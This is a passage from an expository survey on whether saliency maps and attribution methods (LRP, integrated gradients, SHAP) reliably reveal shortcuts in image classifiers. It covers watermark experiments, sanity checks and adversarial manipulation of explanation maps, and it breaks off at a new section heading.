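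The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the model's output back through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the output. The neural network's maps marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector maps often marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing this.

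Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the watermark made practically no difference to the neural network's output.

Researchers often call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions and could not answer when the questioner's face was hidden.

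The edits show that the classifier relied on the watermark. The heat map helped by drawing the researchers' attention to the corner with the watermark, but it is weaker evidence of that reliance. A map that marks a watermark is informative only if it would have looked different for a model that ignored the watermark.

### The same watermark in three kinds of training data

*Feature salience* tests this directly. The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset using a translucent, light-coloured logo with some text:

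- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, so it helps to predict the label.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it, so it says nothing about the label.
- In the third version, no picture has it.

They trained 25 neural networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points per split. They then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the average AUC for telling dogs from cats.

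| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data had clearly learned to rely on the watermark. They did best when it still indicated a dog and much worse when it did not. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three tests.

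For each test picture, the researchers made one copy with the watermark and one without, and computed heat maps for both. They used integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, and two further methods. Gradient SHAP is a randomised relative of integrated gradients, and deconvolution is a modified gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network. They summarised each map by the relative importance of the watermark:

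RIW = (average |φᵢ| over the watermark's pixels) / (average |φᵢ| over all pixels)

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels score twice as high as the average pixel. If heat maps reveal what a network has learned, RIW should be much higher for networks trained on confounded data than for networks trained on balanced data. If the methods simply respond to salient parts of the picture, such as bright areas and sharp edges, RIW would depend mostly on whether the test picture has a watermark.

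For comparison, they computed RIW for the Laplace filter, an edge detector that uses no model. The filter subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours' values. The table shows the average RIW for dog pictures with the watermark.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
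| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge detector | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

For the same pictures without the watermark, every value was between 0.97 and 1.24. The watermark therefore stood out in the heat maps of all the networks, including those for which it had been useless in training. An engineer who saw it in the map of a balanced network could easily conclude that the network was using a shortcut.

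Whether the test picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW (R²), depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. Scores were consistently a little higher after confounded training, but an engineer without a network trained on balanced data for comparison couldn't notice this.

The watermark scored highest in the networks trained without watermarks. A shortcut detector should do the opposite, because these networks could not have learned the shortcut. When all three kinds of training are included, the training data explain between 8% and 31% of the variation. Moving the watermark to a random place in each picture gave similar results.

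### Why bright pixels score highly

The formula for integrated gradients suggests why a light watermark stands out. If the baseline is an all-black picture, in which every pixel is 0, the score becomes

φᵢ = xᵢ · (average slope between the baseline and the input)

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient for that pixel, so a black pixel, with value 0, scores 0 regardless of how the model uses it, while a white pixel, with value 1, scores the full gradient. LRP-ε behaves similarly because it is equivalent to gradient times input for a common type of network without constant terms.

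The researchers reversed the colour code to check the role of brightness, so that 0 meant the lightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures look the same to a person, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now scored lower when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution, LRP-αβ and the edge detector still gave the watermark a higher score.

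With the reversed code, a baseline of 0 is a white picture, so the method compares the image with white. A light watermark is close to white, which leaves little difference to attribute to it. The scores can be defended on these grounds, but an engineer looking for shortcuts might still find the watermark under one colour code and miss it under the other.

A second experiment in *Feature salience* used the lightness of the whole picture as the shortcut. The researchers took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as three channels for hue, lightness and saturation. For the confounded data, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. For the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The networks trained on confounded data had an AUC of 0.97 on similarly confounded pictures but 0.64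 on balanced ones.

In the confounded data, unusual darkness and unusual brightness were both informative. If the scores reflected this information, the lightness channel should have scored highly in both dark and bright pictures. Four of the five methods instead gave it higher scores in bright pictures and lower scores in dark ones, whatever the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave it slightly higher scores in both, but only for the confounded networks.

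### Objections to the watermark experiment

A high score for an unfamiliar watermark may describe the model correctly. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 on balanced ones, so the watermark disturbed their predictions. *Feature salience* reports the networks' accuracy, but not how much each output changed when the watermark was added. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the high RIW reflects an effect on the output. Networks trained on balanced data may also use the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to recover the animal underneath. In either case, the map could be faithful to the model and still lead an engineer to suspect a shortcut that does not exist.

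The watermark was also a fairly weak shortcut. Used alone, it would give an AUC of 0.80 on the confounded data, compared with 0.90 for the animals themselves. The confounded networks would therefore be expected to keep relying on the animals, and their heat maps might differ only modestly. The lightness experiment partly addresses this objection. Its shortcut affected accuracy far more, but the scores still depended mainly on the brightness of the test picture. The gap between bright and dark pictures was, however, somewhat wider for the confounded networks.

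A visible watermark does not always dominate the heat map. In the pictures by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the neural network did not use the horse watermark, and its heat maps did not mark it. That network had first learned from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. *Feature salience* used one fairly small type of network, trained from scratch, and the default settings of each attribution method. Its watermark covered about 12% of the picture. The size of the effect may well differ for other networks and other marks.

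Finally, RIW takes the absolute values of the scores, so it ignores their signs. If a network treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", the watermark's pixels should on balance have positive scores for that label, but in a balanced network they need not. An older set of experiments shows that this difference can matter a great deal.

### Maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the first, and recomputed the heat map after each step. A map that stays the same doesn't depend on what the model learned, so it cannot be useful for debugging.

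The plain gradient passed this test, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, however, failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. They can seem convincing because the edges in a photograph of a bird mostly belong to the bird.

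With the signs removed, maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input kept a high rank correlation with the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, so in a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background scores 0 with any weights and the map always has the shape of the digit. Shared zeros also raise the rank correlation, as *A Note about* showed with random lists.

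In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. The gradient maps changed substantially. In the integrated gradients maps, many values changed sign, but the digit was still clearly visible, so an analyst might have accepted the map as a reasonable explanation of a network that had learned nothing about digits.

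A weakness of these tests is that most of the pictures contain only one object. A good map of a trained network should mark that object, and so does an edge detector, so the two can look similar even when the method depends on the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with both a digit and a shape. One network was trained to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. The maps marked whichever object determined the label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper concludes that the original results depend on the data, and that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

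This is a fair reply to the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but the practical worry remains because most photographs don't contain a second object that the model is known to ignore. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original tests and again found that explanations from methods that leave the gradients unmodified change when the model's weights are randomized.

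The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it does not show that a method describes the model correctly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of image model, finds that the maps change greatly when the weights are random, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. But a random-number generator seeded with the weights would also produce a completely different map if the weights changed.

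### Hospital tags that nobody mentioned

The most direct test of shortcut detection comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the image.

Researchers trained models to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. For each task, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a small text tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, every pre-puberty image had the tag "MGH".

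To check that a model relied on the signal, they took pictures that it did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and counted how many changed to that class:

spurious score = P(model predicts class j for x with the signal | model does not predict j for x)

A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all the signals and classes. This avoids the weak shortcut of the cat and dog experiment and establishes what each model uses without a heat map.

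They then compared heat maps using SSIM, an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High values are good.
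- The unknown-signal measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model for a picture without the signal. High values are bad, because the spurious model then looks normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a normal and a spurious model for a picture with the signal. High values are bad here too, because the normal model then looks spurious.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture.

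| Measure and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown signal, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

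When the picture contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps marked it reasonably well. They did much worse with the blur, possibly because these methods tend to mark edges and the blur shortcut is an absence of edges. The size of this failure is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives 0.70 for the gradient and 0.92 for guided backpropagation in what appears to be the same comparison with blur, and does not explain the difference.

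The false alarms are the more worrying result. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For the dog breeds, the normal models' gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to this ideal map, compared with 0.71 for the models that relied on the tag. Someone who used this similarity to pick out the model that relied on the tag would have picked the wrong one. Later findings on watermarked cats and dogs agree with this result.

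The unknown-signal figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a shortcut if the picture doesn't contain it. But a similarity of 0.37 is weak by their own rule, so the spurious and normal models had rather different maps. The difference might come from the shortcut or just from training two networks separately. The paper does not compare pairs of normal models, which would help settle this. The engineer in their example has only one model anyway, so they could not see a difference between two.

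### What people and classifiers can see in the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants examined a dog-breed classifier and said on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. Each participant saw SmoothGrad heat maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions.

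Among people who had received no warning, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps. The heat maps made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The warning did not help the people with heat maps, whose median was still 3. Only the group that received the warning and used TCAV had a median below the middle of the scale, at 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so it can test for a shortcut such as a hospital tag only if somebody already suspects it.

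Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heat maps may contain the information needed to detect a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from a heat map whether the model relies on a shortcut. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained the classifier on heat maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each.

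On a dataset of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with maps from integrated gradients. On a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time. That accuracy held even for pictures of 3D shapes that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class it was linked to. The maps of those pictures show nothing a person would recognise as a sign of the shortcut.

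They also criticise the similarity measures. In their toy example, perfect heat maps scored 1.00 on the known-signal measure, and maps of pure noise scored 0.97. The result must depend on how one makes the noise, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random pictures. But it shows that a high score can be meaningless without a baseline. Classifier accuracy has an obvious baseline, because guessing gives 50%.

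However, the classifier had an advantage that the engineer lacks, because it was trained on the maps of 140 models labelled by whether they used a particular shortcut. To train such a classifier, someone has to know the shortcut and plant it in dozens of models. The shortcut was unknown only in that some of the test pictures did not show it. The experiment is good evidence that a shortcut leaves traces in the maps, at least for simple shapes, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

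### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

If the engineer does suspect the hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise computing heat maps for images that contain the tag, and for the output class that the tag goes with in the training data. A map of an untagged X-ray, or a map for another class, may not reveal the tag's influence. Keeping the signs of the scores also makes sense, because they distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

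If the tag then stands out, the suspicion should grow, but perhaps not by much. As an invented example, suppose that one model in five relies on its tag, that the heat map marks the tag for 95% of those models, and that it also marks the tag for 80% of the others. The probability that a model with a marked tag relies on it is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

which is hardly more than the 20% the engineer started with. A map that leaves the tag unmarked doesn't settle the matter either, since reversing the colour code was enough to lower the score of a watermark that the networks did use.

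The better test is to edit the pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses and the sports car. The engineer can add the tag to a few hundred X-rays without one, remove it from a few hundred that have one, and count how many predictions change. This shows directly whether the tag affects the output, without an attribution method. A heat map can confirm a suspected shortcut only when the shortcut is visible, the picture contains it, and the map would look different for a model that ignored it. Anyone who can check the last condition can usually also do the editing test.

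Heat maps would be more valuable if they could reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects, since an engineer can't edit a signal without knowing what it is. But the engineer first has to look at an image that contains the signal. If a tag appears on 1% of the X-rays, an engineer who inspects 50 random heat maps has a 61% chance of never seeing it. A blurred background may go unnoticed even if it is in every map. Even a visible mark helps only if the engineer realises that it is irrelevant to the task, which is easier with snow behind a wolf than with an unfamiliar detail in an X-ray.

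Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with their own neural network, the one that had ignored the horse watermark. The network required square pictures, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 object classes by hand without noticing this.

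They found it with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes heat maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so that a person has to examine only a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For the Fisher vector classifier, it produced four groups of horse pictures. In one group the maps marked the horse and rider, in another they marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and in the remaining two they marked the watermark, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide photographs.

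Sorting the maps makes people more likely to notice a rare or unexpected pattern, and it revealed the padding, which manual inspection had missed. But sorting cannot correct errors in the maps. If a method marks every bright watermark, the watermarked pictures may form their own group even when the model ignores the watermark. Each group is therefore a hypothesis to test by editing the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for the aeroplanes by changing how they padded the pictures, and the network's output changed strongly.

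## Photographs changed invisibly

The watermark experiments compared networks that had learned different things. One can also keep the network fixed and change the picture so slightly that nobody notices. Sometimes the prediction stays the same but the explanation does not. A model that outputs the larger of its two inputs shows how this can happen:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

The output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). The table gives the scores for x₁ and x₂ at the two points, with a baseline of zero for methods that need one.

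| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

The gradient gives all the credit to whichever input is larger. Integrated gradients do the same with a baseline of (0, 0), because the straight line from there to either point never crosses the boundary x₁ = x₂, where the slope changes. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), the line to the first point crosses the boundary, and the scores change only from (0.02, 0.48) at the first point to (0, 0.50) at the second. The Shapley value of x₁ at the first point is 0.505, the average of the 1.00 it contributes if it is added first and the 0.01 it contributes if it is added second.

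Measured instability also depends on the metric. All three methods in the table swap the order of the features, so each has a top-1 intersection of 0. But the change in the scores divided by the distance between the inputs is 100 for the gradient and integrated gradients, and 1 for the Shapley value.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general limit on how far such scores can move. If L is the largest change in the model's output per unit of change in its input, and d is the number of features, then

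‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

This holds for occlusion, Baseline Shapley and interventional Shapley values. The limit for observational Shapley values is looser, because the likely values of the missing features may also change quickly. A similar guarantee for the gradient would require the model's slope to change slowly, but the slope of max(x₁, x₂) jumps. The guarantee is weak for photographs, because 2√d is about 776 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far above the changes they observed.

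### Attacks on 512 photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues posted their study of this problem in 2017 and published it in 2019. They looked for the small change δ that alters the explanation I most, according to some measure of difference D:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and the same predicted label for x and x + δ

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit of ε = 8 lets each colour value change by about 3%. The researchers compared three ways of choosing δ:

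- Random noise adds or subtracts ε at each pixel, without any aim.
- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k pixels that scored highest in the original map.
- The centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average position of the pixels weighted by their scores, as far as possible.

The last two take 300 small steps, each in the direction that changes the map fastest, and keep the picture whose map changed most among those that still get the original label. The researchers took the absolute value of each score and divided it by the sum of these values, so a map that only became stronger or weaker overall would not count as changed.

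The attacker needs the slope of the gradient to find the right direction for each step, but many networks don't provide a useful one because they use ReLUs, units that pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Sarpong and Commey note that the output of such a network is linear in pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. One example is the function max(x₁, x₂), which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The slope of the gradient is zero within a piece, which gives the attacker no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search, and the resulting pictures also worked against the original network.

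They attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They tested the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference picture back through the network. With ε = 8, random noise alone reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after the change to less than 30% for all three methods. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%, since a picture has about 50,000 pixels. The deliberate attacks changed the maps much more than noise did, and the change was significant even at ε = 2. In the three examples that open the paper, the network became more confident in its label while the map became meaningless.

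Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. This seems plausible because they average many slopes, although averaging didn't help in the max example.

The 30% figure makes the effect of random noise look worse than it was. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small patches of high scores appeared and disappeared. They found that, of the three measures, the movement of the centre of mass best matched their visual impression of the change. A reader could still use a map affected by random noise to see roughly where the network responds, but not to identify which individual pixels matter.

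### Explanations that point to training pictures

Influence functions, which score training examples rather than pixels, have the same weakness. Each score estimates how much the error on a test picture would change if a training picture were given more weight during training. A user can then look at the most influential pictures to see which examples the network's answer depends on.

Ghorbani and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that already recognised many kinds of object, using 1,000 pictures to teach it to distinguish roses from sunflowers. The retrained network was 97.5% accurate. They then changed 200 test pictures in a single step, choosing the direction that most reduced the influence of the top three training pictures.

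With ε = 8, an average of only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five. The influence scores before and after the attack were almost uncorrelated. In one case, the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the training pictures given as the explanation changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to red and pink roses. Random noise had much less effect here, lowering the rank correlation to about 0.8 and usually leaving the most influential pictures in place.

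### Curvature and the number of pixels

To explain why the maps change, Ghorbani and colleagues treat each entry of the gradient as a function of the picture. Over a short step, a function changes by roughly its slope times the length of the step. If S is the score for the predicted label, this gives

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives Hᵢⱼ = ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. For a linear model H is zero, so an attacker cannot change the gradient.

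The next simplest model is a single neuron, S = g(w·x), where w is a list of weights and g is a curve. Its gradient is g′(w·x)w and its Hessian is g″(w·x)wwᵀ. A small step δ therefore changes every feature's score by the fraction

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

The number of features matters because of the term w·δ. An attacker can set δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), so that the contributions from all the features add up to w·δ = ε · Σ|wᵢ|. If w has length 1 and its d weights are all the same size, 1/√d, then w·δ = ε√d. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 for 100 features but about 3.9 for the 150,000 colour values of an ImageNet picture. The approximation is no longer accurate for such a large change, but the attacker still gains from having more pixels.

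With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of w·δ is 0.01, whatever the number of features. This helps explain why a deliberate attack has so much more effect than random noise of the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that pictures from CIFAR-10, which have only 32 × 32 pixels, were harder to attack than ImageNet pictures. That fits the argument, although they used a different network for each dataset.

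But the single neuron cannot reproduce the experimental results. Every feature's score changes by the same fraction, so the order of the features stays the same, as does the map once it is divided by its total. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the step that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most.

An attacker needs at least two neurons. Take S = g(w₁·x) + g(w₂·x), where g rises more and more steeply. The gradient is

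g′(w₁·x)w₁ + g′(w₂·x)w₂

so the map is a mixture of two patterns, w₁ and w₂. A step that raises w₁·x and lowers w₂·x makes the first pattern stronger and the second weaker. If the attacker chooses the amounts correctly, the two effects on S cancel and the prediction stays the same.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether this is possible in real networks. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, they measured the angle between the direction that changes the score fastest and the direction that changes the gradient fastest. The two were generally close to perpendicular, which is enough for an attacker to change the gradient with little effect on the score. Two directions chosen at random among thousands of colour values would also be nearly perpendicular, so the result does not reveal any special structure.

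The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero except at the boundaries between its linear pieces, so the formula describes the smoothed network that the attackers used for their search. In the original network, the gradient jumps each time the picture crosses a boundary.

### How different is a different map?

Top-k intersection treats a high score that moves one pixel the same as one that moves across the picture. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) argues that this exaggerates the fragility, and proposes counting a top-k pixel as kept if it lies within a few pixels of a top-k pixel in the other map.

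They added random noise to ImageNet pictures and computed maps for ResNet-50, a larger network than SqueezeNet. For integrated gradients, the average overlap in the top 1,000 pixels was 26%, rising to 71% when they allowed shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. For the simple gradient, the overlap rose from 38% to 79%. Integrated gradients were less stable than the simple gradient by both measures, the reverse of the order found with SqueezeNet.

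Allowing a shift of three pixels places a 7 × 7 window around each of the 1,000 pixels. If the windows did not overlap, they would cover 49,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in the picture, and almost any map would pass. High scores tend to cluster, so the real coverage is probably much smaller, but it is hard to know how good 71% is without the figure for two unrelated maps.

Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps, one from an original picture of a flower and one from a changed copy. They report that 70% of the responses agreed with their measure and 30% with top-k intersection. However, they counted a response as agreeing with their measure even if the participant preferred the map of the changed picture. The survey suggests that people often don't mind the changes in the map, but it isn't evidence that the two maps contain the same information.

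Results are mixed for newer networks and medical pictures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues attacked eight networks with a top-k attack that could change each colour value by less than 1%. For pictures of skin lesions and a ResNet-50, the gradient maps before and after the attack had a visual similarity (SSIM) of 0.29, compared with 0.62 for SmoothGrad. But for retinal scans and a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, maps from a version of LRP had a similarity of 1.00. The attack had practically no effect on those maps, though a better attack might have changed them.

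Repetto and colleagues also tested ordinary disturbances such as lower contrast, which barely affected the networks' accuracy on the skin pictures. For one network, DenseNet-121, the similarity between the maps was 0.95 for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, and 0.60 for SmoothGrad. But SmoothGrad was more stable when measured by the plain distance between the maps, at 8.6 against 11.9 for Grad-CAM++. A hospital looking for the most stable method would first have to decide which kind of change matters to its doctors.

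### Is the network at fault?

A changed map may describe the network accurately. At (1.00, 0.99), the function max(x₁, x₂) responds to small changes in x₁ and ignores small changes in x₂. At (0.99, 1.00), it does the opposite. A gradient that stayed the same would be wrong at one of the two points. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, cites research that attributes changed maps to weaknesses in the network, such as decision boundaries that are not smooth, rather than to the attribution methods.

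Ghorbani and colleagues concede part of this. They trace the fragility to the curvature of the network and say they did not explore how interpretable the network itself was. They also say their results do not make explanations meaningless, just as attacks on predictions do not make neural networks useless.

If the instability comes from the network, training it differently should make the same method more stable. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found this effect in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and searched for the small change that turned the gradient map furthest from its original direction. They scaled every map to the same length so that only the pattern counted, and subtracted a penalty if the prediction changed.

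With ordinary training, the average sensitivity was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). With a larger learning rate, which makes the network take bigger steps during training, it fell to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The researchers' explanation is that large steps tend to end in solutions where the network's output curves less as the picture changes. The effect was much smaller for a vision transformer (0.11 to 0.07). It often did not extend to maps based on a transformer's attention weights, which a larger learning rate can make less stable.

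One of their comparisons shows why stability is not enough. When they replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with smoother units, the sensitivity fell to 0.00, but so did the network's usefulness. Its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. (Smoothing can work much better than this, as later attempts to defend against targeted manipulation show.)

Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for methods that remove features. They found that Shapley values were more stable in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and write that attribution robustness "in some sense reduces to model robustness".

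The choice of method still matters, because the gradient and the Shapley value differ greatly for the same function max(x₁, x₂). Deleting x₁ at (1.00, 0.99) by setting it to 0 lowers the output by only 0.01, because x₂ is still 0.99. Deleting x₂ changes nothing. At the other point, the two effects are reversed. The function therefore responds to small changes only in x₁ at one point and only in x₂ at the other, while the effect of deleting either input differs by only 0.01 between the points.

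An engineer who wants the slope gets the right answer from the gradient at both points. A doctor choosing a biopsy site probably reads the highlighted region as the part of the image on which the diagnosis depends. For the doctor, scores of 1 and 0 would be wrong even if they never changed, because either input alone is enough for almost the same output. To test for this in photographs, one could cover the regions that each map highlights, in both the original and the changed picture, and compare the drops in the network's score. If covering each region lowers the score by about the same amount in both pictures, the network still relies on the same regions, and the change in the map is misleading for the doctor's purpose.

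### Comparing inputs that the model scores alike

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two kinds of fault by changing which inputs they compare. They argue that a network may process two pictures differently even if they look alike to a person. In one of their examples, adding faint noise to copies of a picture caused a network to misclassify about half of them.

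They therefore call a second picture x̃ similar to x only if it is close to x and the network gives the predicted class y nearly the same score F_y:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

Here δ is a limit on the difference in scores, not a change to the picture. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of such pictures:

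OSR(x) = average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖

Lower values mean more stability. To find similar pictures, they trained a separate generator for each original. Each generator learned to produce variations that another network could not distinguish from copies of the original, and extra penalties controlled the class and its score.

They tested eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they used one well-trained network and one they had stopped training after one or two passes through the data. The two X-ray networks, for example, were 94.5% and 76.5% accurate. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which compares each picture with nearby training pictures, ranked them differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the undertrained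 one.

Kiourti and colleagues take the consistent order as a sign that OSR measures the attribution method and not the network. They may be right, but there are other possible reasons. OSR uses the raw distance between explanations, so a method that produces small scores has an advantage, and one that gave every pixel a score of 0 would be rated perfectly stable. If the ranking partly reflects the typical size of each method's scores, that could also keep it the same across networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the maps before comparing them.

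The limit on the difference in scores is also generous. Kiourti and colleagues set δ to 5.0, in the units the network uses before it converts its scores to probabilities. With two classes, a drop of 5 in one score can take a prediction from 99.3% to 50%. They chose a high value to include as many similar pictures as possible, and relied on the generator to keep the class the same. The formula they print for the generator's penalty conflicts with their definition, because it penalises a picture whose score has fallen by less than δ but not one whose score has fallen by δ or more. This may be a misprint, since they report that the scores of the generated pictures stayed within the limit.

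Even a perfect version of OSR would not show whether the explanation or the network is at fault. The function max(x₁, x₂) gives exactly the same output at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), so the two inputs are similar under any δ. The gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and OSR would penalize it for this although it is correct at both points. A network can reach the same score in different ways, and comparing outputs cannot reveal this. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues already required the label to stay the same. OSR also limits how much the score for that label may change, which removes some unfair comparisons but does not answer the main objection.

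Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the drop in the network's output after removing them. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the less stable methods but had higher fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Choosing SmoothGrad for its stability would therefore give maps that change less from one picture to the next but are worse at predicting the effect of removing pixels.

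## A dog explained as a cat

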